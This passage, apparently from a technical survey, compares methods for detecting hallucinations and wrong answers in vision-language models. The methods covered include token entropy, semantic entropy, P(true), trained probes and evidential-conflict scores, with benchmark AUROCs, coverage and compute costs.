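The two versions of MM-Vet use the same 218 questions and images, and the models were right about equally often, 55.4% of the time with short answers and 54.6% with long ones. The AUROCs changed a good deal more:

| Method | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Abstention | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| P(true) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
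| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Token entropy works less well on long answers because the wording can vary at many points. A model may split its probability between "She" and "The woman" and still be certain about the umbrella. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026), a study of text models, notes that this kind of entropy doesn't account for what the competing tokens mean. Claim-conditioned probability, one of the baselines that Hoche and colleagues ran, uses an entailment model to compare the meanings of the most likely alternatives at each position, but its average AUROC was 0.629, about the same as plain token entropy, and it took more than three times as long.

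Abstention fails on long answers for a simpler reason. The instruction to answer in detail reduced the abstention rate from 16.8% to 3.3%.

Seifi and colleagues suggest that P(true) does poorly on short answers because a single word gives the model little to evaluate. This doesn't explain why P(true) reached 0.77 on ScienceQA, where the answer is a single number. Having the options in the prompt may help the model check its choice.

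To test whether the multiple-choice format caused this ranking, they removed the answer options from ScienceQA and MMMU. Accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, but token entropy at a temperature of 1, semantic entropy and kernel language entropy remained the best methods, within 0.03 of each other. Answer length therefore seems to matter more than whether the question has options.

The evidence for sentence-length answers is more limited, since it comes from 200 questions in one benchmark. Some of these questions cannot be answered from the image, such as whether a cat is mad. The reference answer is that the cat is mad, so a model that disagrees is marked wrong, and one that abstains looks well calibrated.

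### Weighting the tokens by their link to the image

VIG-TUQ (Visual-Grounding Token Uncertainty Quantification) is the version of Hoche and colleagues' score that combines both kinds of weight described earlier:

score = Σ (*a* *S*ₜ + *b* *A*ₜ) *H*ₜ

Here *S*ₜ is the token's share of the total shift in predictions when the image is removed, *A*ₜ is its share of the attention to the image, and *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 0 to 5. The table compares this method's AUROCs with those of plain token entropy and two sampling methods.

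| Questions | Token entropy | VIG-TUQ | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.627 | 0.653 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| VizWiz | 0.650 | 0.679 | 0.649 | 0.682 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.642 | 0.684 | 0.652 | 0.656 |
| AdVQA | 0.612 | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.646 |

VIG-TUQ leads both sampling methods only on VQA-RAD, where each figure has a margin of error of 0.027. Its small average lead over semantic entropy also depends on one model, Qwen3.5-2B, for which semantic entropy scored only 0.555. Without that model, VIG-TUQ and semantic entropy both average 0.67.

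VIG-TUQ has a clearer advantage in speed. On OK-VQA, it took 0.82 to 2.00 seconds per question, depending on the model, while kernel language entropy took 3.47 to 8.42 seconds.

VIG-TUQ's main results come from tuning *a*, *b* and the attention layer for each combination of model and dataset. When each model uses the same settings for all four datasets, the average AUROC falls from 0.662 to 0.655, which keeps most of the gain over token entropy's 0.633. As few as 100 labelled examples were enough to find competitive settings. Hoche and colleagues did not test P(true), and Seifi and colleagues did not test VIG-TUQ, so it isn't clear which method would do better on the same answers.

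### Self-evaluation improves with model size

In the study by Seifi and colleagues, P(true) was the only method whose AUROC rose steadily with model size across the four models compared.

| Parameters | P(true), all answers | Kernel language entropy, all answers | P(true), long answers | Kernel language entropy, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
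| 26 to 72 billion | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

For the largest models, one forward pass was at least as informative as sampling ten extra answers. On long answers, P(true) let these models answer 53% of questions at 20% risk, compared with 48% for kernel language entropy.

Part of the advantage on long answers may come from a limit of 170 tokens per answer. The three Qwen3-VL models reached this limit on almost all of these questions, and their accuracy on MM-Vet was 8 to 9 points lower with long answers than with short ones. The other nine models gained almost 2 points on average. Some of the errors may therefore be answers that were cut off, which a model can recognise when it rereads them. P(true)'s highest AUROC on MM-Vet's long answers was 0.83, with Qwen3-VL-32B.

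A score that ranks answers well may still lack a usable threshold. On ScienceQA, P(true) had an AUROC of 0.77, but only 64.3% of its decisions were correct when one threshold was used for all benchmarks. This was far below the models' own accuracy of 84.9%.

### What stated confidence depends on

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number works much less well than P(true), although both methods ask the model to assess its own answer. In 80.7% of the replies with a readable number, the model stated the maximum confidence, whether it was right or wrong, so all these answers got the same score. Of all replies, 9.6% had no readable number. Larger models did not solve either problem. P(true) avoids these ties because it uses the probabilities of "True" and "False", which can vary between answers even when the model would always write "True".

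*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities for the same predictions on degraded images, using models of about 2 billion parameters. As its title suggests, the probabilities can contain information about errors that is missing from the stated confidence. Earlier work on degraded images could not make this comparison because it used closed models that did not return probabilities.

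*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested which parts of a model's response affect its stated confidence by replacing parts with very different alternatives. The confidence barely changed in 58–72% of cases with a new answer, about 40% with a new visual part and 18–23% with new reasoning. After training with VL-Calibration, these figures rose to 78–89% for the answer, 82–90% for the visual part and 34–48% for the reasoning.

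If a confidence score stays the same when the answer changes, it cannot be used to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. It can still reflect how hard the question is, which may be why the model that Xiao and colleagues trained with VL-Calibration reached an AUROC of 0.763.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) shows that small, deliberate changes to an image can raise or lower several measures of a model's confidence without changing any token of its answer. Operators should therefore be careful about relying on such scores when users have a reason to tamper with images.

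Abstention is a coarse signal, but the questions it flags are often ones the model gets wrong. For a yes-or-no detector, AUROC = ½ + ½(share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged). On FSVQA, the AUROC of 0.67 and the abstention rate of 13% imply that models abstained on roughly 37% of the questions they got wrong and 3% of those they got right. Abstention still misses most errors, and some small models almost never abstain.

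### Choosing the method by answer length

Seifi and colleagues combine these results in a router that picks a score according to the number of words in the answer:

1. For answers of up to five words, it uses maximum token entropy from a second answer at a temperature of 1.
2. For longer answers, it uses P(true).
3. It converts each score into an estimated probability of error, so that short and long answers are comparable.
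4. As an optional check, the VLM answers again with permission to reply "unknown". If it does, the router ranks the original answer as more suspicious than any answer without an abstention.

| Method | Cost | AUROC, short | AUROC, sentence | AUROC, long | AUROC, all | Coverage at 20% risk, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Router | 2× | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
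| Router with abstention check | 3× | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

The router with the abstention check has the best average AUROC in the study and uses about a quarter of the compute of kernel language entropy. The check raises AUROC by 0.05 but does not increase coverage, so users would not receive more answers at the same risk. The errors it moves up the ranking seem to be ones the system would already have withheld.

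The full router requires sampling. The abstention check always generates another answer, and the short-answer branch generates one more. An operator could avoid both extra answers by omitting the check and scoring one-token answers with rescaled probabilities, but short answers of several tokens would need a different score.

The router's results may also be slightly optimistic. Seifi and colleagues chose its design after comparing the methods on the same benchmarks, although the variants they tried gave similar results. They also evaluated it on the full benchmarks, including the questions they had used to set its thresholds. For LLaVA-Bench, they had used all 60 questions to set the thresholds.

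### How far coverage falls short of its ceiling

Even a perfect detector's coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy/(1 − risk), or accuracy/0.8 at 20% risk. The table compares this limit with the coverage of the best single methods.

| Answer length | Accuracy | Ceiling on coverage | Best single method | Coverage reached | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62.0% | 0.78 | Kernel language entropy | 0.51 | 66% |
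| Sentence | 68.7% | 0.86 | P(true) | 0.65 | 76% |
| Long | 55.6% | 0.70 | P(true) | 0.36 | 52% |

If one answer in five is allowed to be wrong, a perfect detector would let the system answer 70 of every 100 questions with long answers, while P(true) lets it answer 36. Seifi and colleagues attribute the gap to wrong answers that the models give with confidence. They conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment, even at this loose standard.

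The figures for short answers combine benchmarks with very different results. On ScienceQA, the models were right so often that most could answer every question within the permitted risk, whichever detector was used. On MMMU, the ceiling was 0.57, but no method exceeded 0.20. Because coverage on ScienceQA cannot exceed 1, averaging the three benchmarks' ceilings also gives a slightly lower ceiling for short answers, at most 0.76.

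After Seifi and colleagues converted each method's scores into probabilities, the estimated error rates differed from the actual ones by 0.11 to 0.13 on average, about the same as if they had predicted one constant error rate for every answer. This kind of conversion cannot rank a confident wrong answer below a right answer that had a lower score.

Choosing a better VLM can raise coverage more than choosing a better detector. Coverage ranged from 0.20 for Qwen2-VL-2B to 0.61 for InternVL3.5-38B when averaged over P(true), kernel language entropy and token entropy at a temperature of 1. When averaged over all twelve models, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.46 across the detectors.

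## Classifiers trained on internal states

Token probabilities and P(true) follow fixed formulas, and both miss many confident wrong answers. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which internal states tend to accompany errors, so it could catch mistakes that the output probabilities miss. The probe in Vo and colleagues' study did this when semantic entropy barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

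### How to make a probe

1. Collect. The VLM answers several thousand questions that have reference answers.
2. Label. People or a judge model mark each answer as hallucinated or not.
3. Store. For each answer, the operator saves the VLM's internal state at a chosen layer and token, usually a list of a few thousand numbers.
4. Fit. A training procedure finds the weights that best predict the labels. The simplest probe is logistic regression, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)), where *h* is the internal state, *w* holds one weight for each number in it, and *b* is a constant.
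5. Set a threshold. The operator chooses it on labelled answers that played no part in the training.

Suppose the state has only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 0.8 and 0.5, and *b* is −0.6. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, which gives a hallucination probability of 0.62.

The operator does these steps once per model. After that, the probe adds very little computation, because the VLM already computes the internal state when it answers a question. In *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026), running 10,000 questions through eight VLMs and training all the probes took about ten hours on one RTX 4090 graphics card. That time includes prefill, storing the states and training, but apparently not generating the 80,000 answers or labelling them with GPT-4. A trained probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds per question. *HALP* puts this at under 1% of the time needed to generate 100 tokens,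 but the share would be larger for the yes-or-no questions that make up two-thirds of its data.

### Moving the sampling into training

A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy instead of errors. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) does this for text models with logistic regression. For each training question, the model gives several answers, and their semantic entropy is labeled high or low. The probe learns to predict this label from the model's internal state during a single forward pass. One version uses the state just before the model starts to answer.

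If an operator trains a probe on 2,000 questions with ten samples each, the model has to generate 20,000 answers. Ordinary semantic entropy would require the same number for the first 2,000 user questions, so the probe reduces the total only after that. It then saves ten generations per question until the operator changes the model and has to train a new probe.

The labels require no reference answers, so an operator could train the probe on questions from users. But the probe has the same main weakness as semantic entropy, because it learns to classify the states behind a repeated wrong answer as safe. It also only approximates semantic entropy, and *SEReDeEP* (2025), which applies the idea to models that answer from retrieved documents, cites earlier work for a loss of about 10% in precision.

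*Semantic Entropy Probes* nevertheless argues that probes trained to predict semantic entropy are better than ones trained on correctness. This is plausible when the questions differ from those used in training, because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts that the model's internal states may not contain.

### Scoring a question before the answer exists

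Kogilathota and colleagues also read the VLM's internal state before it generated any text, but they trained their probes on hallucination labels. Their questions came from six benchmarks. GPT-4 labelled the answers by comparing each one with the reference, without seeing the image. It labelled an answer a hallucination only if the answer invented something, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong. GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of 200 examples.

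For each VLM, they trained separate probes on three kinds of representation:

- Visual features: the average output of the image encoder, before the decoder processes anything.
- Last image token: the decoder's state at the end of the image.
- Last question token: the decoder's state at the end of the prompt, which can draw on both the image and the question.

The table shows the AUROCs, using the decoder's final layer for the two token states.

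| VLM | Visual features | Last image token | Last question token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In seven of the eight models, classifiers detect hallucinations best from the last question token. FastVLM is the exception, and its best AUROC at any layer was 0.71, so an operator can't assume that a location that works in one model will work in another.

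These AUROCs are high, but many of the flags were false alarms because hallucinations were rare. Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated on about 6% of the questions. At the threshold that best balanced false alarms against misses, its probe caught 57% of the hallucinations, and 49% of its flags were correct. For Molmo, the figures were 80% and 54%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kogilathota and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test answers. They also tested no other detectors, so we don't know how well token entropy or P(true) would have done on the same questions.

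For short answers, a classifier that scores the model's internal state before the first token is generated can still use information about the answer. The decoder converts its final state at the end of the prompt directly into probabilities for that token. If the question is "Is there an umbrella?", this state already determines how probable "yes" and "no" are.

A detector that runs before generation has much less information about longer answers. Suppose a VLM would answer "an umbrella", which is correct, in 60% of samples and "a cane" in 40%. Before sampling, the detector can do no better than predict a 40% risk of error, whichever answer the user receives. If the VLM always chooses the most probable token, the answer no longer varies, but the state at the end of the prompt may not reveal words that the model works out later. The detector also can't identify which object in a caption is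 false, because the caption hasn't been generated yet. However, it does let a system decline a risky question, or pass it to a stronger model, without generating an answer first.

A probe on visual features doesn't receive the question, so it gives the same score to "What is the woman holding?" and "Where is she?" when they are asked about the same image. The AUROC of 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL therefore means that some images led to wrong answers much more often than others. The probe may have learned which images are hard to read. It may also have learned to recognise the benchmarks, since the diagrams in MathVista, a set of mathematical questions, look very different from the photographs in POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present.

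### Reading the states behind a finished answer

*FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several signals from a single generation once the VLM has answered. These are the log-probability, entropy and hidden state of each answer token, and the image encoder's representation of each patch. A small network condenses each signal into 64 numbers, assigns it a weight and returns the probability of a hallucination.

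Tong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-32B to label the answers. Using the image and the reference, the model estimated the probabilities that an answer agreed with the reference, contradicted it or could not be verified. They labelled the answer as hallucinated if the last two probabilities added up to more than the first. In a check of 100 answers per dataset, which excluded ambiguous questions, human annotators agreed with 95% to 99% of the labels.

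The classifiers were trained on 2,000 answers from each dataset. HaloQuest includes many questions with false premises, such as what colour a girl's earrings are when she isn't wearing any. VQA v2 has ordinary questions about photographs. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over InstructBLIP, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | P(true) | Logistic regression | FaithSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
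| HalLoc-VQA | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| HaloQuest | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| VQA v2 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

FaithSCAN clearly outperformed the other methods on HalLoc-VQA, but simple logistic regression did as well on HaloQuest, and P(true), which needs no training, did as well on VQA v2. FaithSCAN had the highest AUROC in three of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Semantic entropy did poorly throughout, which Tong and colleagues attribute to long, detailed answers that are hard to cluster.

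The FaithSCAN network takes only about 0.01 seconds per answer, but generating the answer and collecting its signals took 16 to 19 seconds. In total, P(true) took 11 to 12 seconds and semantic entropy took 14 to 26. With InstructBLIP, semantic entropy was faster than FaithSCAN. The VLM computes most of FaithSCAN's signals anyway, so the delay probably comes from how the code collects and stores them.

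The hidden states of the answer tokens were the most informative of the token signals, followed by entropy. Log-probability added little. The image patches helped considerably on POPE, but much less on HalLoc-VQA and VQA v2, where the questions require more reasoning.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VIB-Probe*, use more of the model's internal states. They read the output of every attention head in every layer, which for LLaVA-1.5-7B means 1,024 heads. With so many inputs, a probe can easily learn coincidences in the training data. They limit this with a variational information bottleneck, which compresses the inputs into 256 numbers and penalises the probe for the information it keeps:

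loss = prediction error + β KL(*q*(*z* | *v*) ‖ *N*(0, *I*))

Here *v* is the set of head outputs, *z* is the compressed version, and *q* is the distribution that the probe assigns to *z*. The penalty is zero if *q* is the same standard normal distribution for every answer, in which case *z* contains no information about *v*. Keeping information in *z* lowers the total loss only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. Without the penalty, the AUPRC for LLaVA-1.5-7B on M-HalDetect, a set of human-annotated captions, fell from 0.82 to 0.72.

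The following AUROCs are averages over four VLMs. The plain probe reads the hidden states of the last layer, and DHCP is a classifier that reads attention between the text and the image.

| Benchmark | Mean token entropy | Plain probe | DHCP | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| AMBER | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| M-HalDetect | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| COCO captions | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

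VIB-Probe leads DHCP by 0.01 to 0.02, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues did not measure how much time either one adds.

The results on POPE and AMBER are also less relevant to deployment than they seem, because the VLMs did not write the answers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues supplied a right and a wrong answer to each question and recorded the model's states as it processed them. A probe can do well on this task by detecting when the supplied answer differs from the one the model would have chosen. LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 82.6% of POPE questions right, so this strategy alone would give an AUROC of about 0.83. It would be useless in deployment, where the answer being checked is always the model's own. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote all the COCO captions, so the probes for the other three VLMs were also trained on another model's text.

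### Finding the false word

A score for the whole answer is of limited use when only a few words of a caption are wrong. Park and colleagues used their HalLoc dataset to train HalLocalizer, which gives each word separate probabilities of being an object, attribute, relation or scene hallucination. It combines VisualBERT, which processes text and images together, with four linear classifiers. One version receives the VLM's last hidden states, and another uses only the text and the image. Training took an average of ten hours on four A6000 graphics cards.

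The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged words that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated words that the detector flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Text | Hidden states from | Object | Attribute | Relation | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | InternVL | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Short answers | None | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Sentences | InternVL | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
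| Sentences | None | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Captions | InternVL | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Captions | None | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

On captions, the detector did much better without the VLM's internal states. Park and colleagues suggest that these states reflect uncertainty less reliably in longer texts, but leave the question open. The data may also contribute, because GPT-4 inserted the hallucinations and InternVL's states therefore come from reading false phrases rather than generating them. A detector given the text might also learn to recognise GPT-4's edits. To test this, researchers could insert true phrases in the same way and check whether the detector flags them.

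HalLocalizer scores 0.95 on short answers when all four hallucination types are counted together, but flagging every word would score the same because about 91% of the words in these answers are hallucinated. Its overall score on captions is more meaningful, at 0.71 compared with 0.17 for LLaVA's token log-probabilities. Human raters confirmed 91% of the labeled hallucinations they checked, so the labels are imperfect.

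### Unfamiliar questions and models

An operator rarely has labelled answers to the exact questions users will ask. Tong and colleagues therefore trained FaithSCAN on one dataset and tested it on the others. The table shows their AUROCs averaged over the three VLMs.

| Trained on | Tested on HalLoc-VQA | Tested on HaloQuest | Tested on VQA v2 | Tested on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalLoc-VQA | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
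| HaloQuest | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| VQA v2 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| All datasets | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

On HalLoc-VQA, HaloQuest and VQA v2, FaithSCAN averages 0.75 when trained on the same dataset and 0.58 when trained on a different one. Semantic entropy averages 0.59 and P(true) 0.67, so P(true) is the better choice for an operator without suitable training data. Logistic regression transfers to a different dataset almost as well as FaithSCAN, so FaithSCAN's more elaborate design hardly helps with transfer.

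The probe trained on HalLoc-VQA did worse than guessing on HaloQuest, possibly because correct answers require different behaviour in the two datasets. Some HaloQuest questions have a false premise that the model should reject, and its internal states when it does so may resemble those behind a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend training on more diverse data. The last row of the table only partly supports this. The probe trained on all the datasets avoids the worst failures, but it wasn't tested on an unfamiliar dataset, and its average on the three datasets is 0.04 lower than with separate probes.

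Zhang, Wu and colleagues report better transfer with VIB-Probe. They trained it and a plain probe on the part of POPE that asks about common objects, then tested both on the other benchmarks. The plain probe's performance fell by 32.4% on M-HalDetect, and VIB-Probe's fell by less. They take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out dataset-specific patterns. VIB-Probe also held up better when they rotated, blurred or brightened the test images. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.89, while the plain probe's fell from 0.95 to 0.77.

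HALP's average AUROC also varied by question type, from 0.88 for objects to 0.80 for attributes and 0.71 for relations. The object and attribute labels may be swapped, because one part of the paper reverses the question counts that another part gives for them. The figure for relations is based on few errors. Qwen2.5-VL got only about 15 of the 1,720 relation questions wrong, which would leave about three errors in the test set.

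*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) may explain such differences. It identifies parts of the network that contribute to false answers on POPE and intervenes on them. In three of the five models, the intervention removed 36% to 47% of relation errors on AMBER, but attribute errors seemed to involve partly different circuits. A probe trained on questions about objects may therefore miss some signals that accompany attribute errors.

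A probe trained on one VLM can't be used directly on another because their internal states differ in size and meaning. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 of each. HALP, FaithSCAN and VIB-Probe need a new probe for every model. HalLocalizer's second version doesn't, because it uses only the text and the image, but another model may make different kinds of errors. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which describes a competition for hallucination detectors, warns that benchmarks built from a few fixed models make it hard to distinguish progress from overfitting to those models. Its dataset contains 20,000 samples from five VLMs in four languages.

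### Whether the probe has learned to detect hallucination

A probe can predict errors by detecting which questions are difficult, without checking the answer against the image. This is still useful for deciding which answers to withhold. If the probe instead relies on features specific to the benchmark, its score may not predict how well it works in deployment.

HALP is especially prone to this problem because its training and test questions come from the same mixture of benchmarks. The average hallucination rate was 47% on questions about video and the order of events, 21% on questions about knowledge and identity, and 7% on questions about attributes. With these rates, a detector that used only the subject area of each question would reach an AUROC of about 0.64. The probes must have learned more than the subject area, since their average AUROC within each of the two largest areas was 0.86.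 But each area can still combine benchmarks that differ in wording and error rate.

Probes on the last question token at the decoder's earliest layer reached 0.86 for Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4. The network has done little to relate the question to the image by that point, so these probes may rely mainly on the wording of the prompt. Kogilathota and colleagues also split the questions at random within each type, so questions about the same image may appear in both training and testing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues used different images for training and testing.

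Kogilathota and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the benchmarks may limit how far their results generalise. A direct test would be to train the probes on five of the benchmarks and test them on the sixth. Another would be to compare right and wrong sampled answers to the same question about the same image, so that the probes can't rely on differences in difficulty or benchmark. This second test works only for probes applied to the finished answer.

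*HaloProbe* (2026) tries to remove shortcuts during training by separating internal features, such as attention weights, from external ones, such as a word's position in the caption and whether it has appeared before. The paper reports that this makes the detector rely less on shortcuts and more robust when the data change.

Good results on a second dataset do not rule out a shortcut. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison of detectors on 5,000 images from Objects365, where the VLMs tended to hallucinate more often than on MSCOCO. The detectors' relative performance was similar on the two datasets, but they also relied on the same shortcut, word position, to a similar extent.

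## Untrained internal scores and the word-position shortcut

An operator needs labelled examples from each VLM to train a probe. Other detectors apply a fixed formula to the same internal states and can score each object in a caption as the model writes it. Chen and colleagues tested five of these scores in their study of internal signals and found that a word's position in the caption alone detects hallucinated objects almost as well as the best of the five.

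### Five scores for a word in a caption

Suppose a VLM is captioning the photograph of the woman at the Louvre and has just written "umbrella". The decoder has an internal state for that word and for each image token, as well as the attention weights that link the word to everything before it. For all five scores, a higher value means the word is more likely to be a hallucination.

- SVAR (Summed Visual Attention Ratio) assumes that a hallucinated word draws less on the image. Its formula is −(1/*H*) Σ *A*(word, image token), where *A* is an attention weight and *H* is the number of attention heads per layer. The sum runs over all image tokens, all heads and a range of layers, by default 5 to 18.
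- PAS (Prelim Attention Score) assumes that a hallucinated word draws more on the text the model has already written. It is (1/*H*) Σ *A*(word, earlier caption token), summed over the earlier caption tokens and the heads of one layer, by default the first.
- Contextual Lens compares the word's state with the state of each image token. It is 1 − max cos(word, image token), where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
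- Internal Confidence ignores the word's own state and asks whether the image tokens predict the word. It applies the decoder's output layer to every image token at every layer, a technique called the logit lens, and takes the highest probability that any of them gives the word. The score is 1 minus that probability.
- GLSim (Global-Local Similarity) uses the logit lens to pick the *k* image tokens that best predict the word. It is 1 − [*w* cos(word, end of prompt) + (1 − *w*) × the mean cosine similarity between the word and those *k* tokens]. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *w* is 0.6 and *k* is 32.

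If one image token gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.4 and none gives "dog" more than 0.01, Internal Confidence is 0.6 for "umbrella" and 0.99 for "dog". But if the image tokens represent the umbrella as a cane, they will predict "cane", and that word will be scored as unlikely to be a hallucination. Chen and colleagues expect scores that use the image to fail this way when the image representations are wrong.

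None of the five scores needs another generation or a second pass over the caption, but Internal Confidence does need some extra computation. LLaVA-1.5-13B has 576 image tokens and 40 layers, so the logit lens produces 23,040 distributions over the whole vocabulary. By a rough count, this takes about half as much computation as prefill, but the detector does it only once per image.

The untrained scores still use some labels. Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS all have settings, such as which layers to read, and Chen and colleagues chose these settings on 500 labelled images for models that the original papers had not covered.

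### Evidence for and against each token

*Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions in the decoder's last step. The decoder's final state is a list of features. The output layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products to get a token's raw score. The paper treats a positive product as evidence for the token and a negative product as evidence against it. Because the raw score is a sum, a token with a little evidence for it and none against it can have the same raw score as a token with a lot of both.

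They measure the contradiction with Dempster–Shafer theory, an extension of probability theory in which some of the belief can remain uncommitted:

1. The detector centres the weights and adjusts the products so that the total amount of evidence is as small as possible.
2. For each token *j* in the vocabulary, it adds up the evidence for the token, *e*ⱼ⁺, and the evidence against it, *e*ⱼ⁻.
3. It calculates the token's support, *s*ⱼ = (exp(*e*ⱼ⁺) − 1) / (Σ exp(*e*⁺) − *J* + 1), where *J* is the size of the vocabulary.
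4. It calculates the opposition, *o*ⱼ = 1 − exp(−*e*ⱼ⁻) / (1 − Π(1 − exp(−*e*⁻))). The sum in step 3 and the product Π here run over all tokens.
5. The conflict is Σ *s*ⱼ*o*ⱼ. The score for an answer is the highest conflict at any of its tokens.

The table shows two cases in which "umbrella" and "cane" are the only possible words.

| | For "umbrella" | Against "umbrella" | For "cane" | Against "cane" | Probability of "umbrella" | Conflict |
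|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little evidence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 0 |
| Contradictory evidence | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 73% | 0.45 |

A detector that reads only the output probabilities can't distinguish these cases.

The published formulas may not measure this. Adding the adjustment in step 1 to the original products cancels the individual weights, so each feature is multiplied only by an average weight. If the code does the same, the score loses most of the information about which features support which word.

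Huang, Liu and colleagues tested the score on PRE-HAL, their own set of multiple-choice questions about images. They report that its AUROC is 0.04 to 0.10 higher than that of the best alternative that needs no sampling, the number of tokens in the answer. Their table also includes self-consistency, which measures how often the most common answer appears among the samples.

| VLM | Conflict | Answer length | Sum of log-probabilities | Semantic entropy | Self-consistency |
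|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A score with an AUROC of 0.24 can still be useful, because reversing the order of the answers would turn it into 0.76. The sum of log-probabilities rises when a model is more confident, so it must be reversed to measure uncertainty. Once reversed, its AUROCs would be 0.76, 0.66 and 0.75, well above conflict on two of the three models and about equal on the third. Self-consistency also did better than conflict on the same two models.

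*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by averaging the conflict over the answer's tokens instead of taking the highest value. It also adds a measure of ignorance, Σ exp(−*e*ⱼ⁻), which is high when there is little evidence against any token. In the example, ignorance is 2 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

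Their headline AUROC of 0.81 for conflict, compared with 0.71 for the best baseline, averages four kinds of failure. Three of these are harmful replies to jailbreak prompts, errors on images altered to deceive the model, and errors on unfamiliar kinds of image. For hallucination, they used questions about objects and relations:

| VLM | Conflict | Ignorance | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
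|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| MoF-7B | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The conflict score beats predictive entropy, which uses only token probabilities, by 0.02 on average. Huang, Wang and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from internal conflict, and that failures on unfamiliar images come mainly from ignorance. The InternVL results don't fit this conclusion, because the ignorance score detected that model's hallucinations much better than the conflict score did.

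The method is much faster than semantic entropy. On InternVL2.5-8B, answering a question took 0.096 seconds and calculating the conflict took under 0.001 seconds, while semantic entropy with ten samples took 0.9 seconds.

### A baseline that ignores the image

Answer length was a surprisingly good baseline on PRE-HAL, and Chen and colleagues used a similar one for captions. It scores each object by the position of its first token, treating later objects as more likely to be hallucinated. It uses neither the image nor the meaning of the words. The table gives averages over six VLMs, each captioning the same 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, with CHAIR labels.

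| Score | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.214 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.703 | 0.410 |
| Token entropy | 0.719 | 0.422 |
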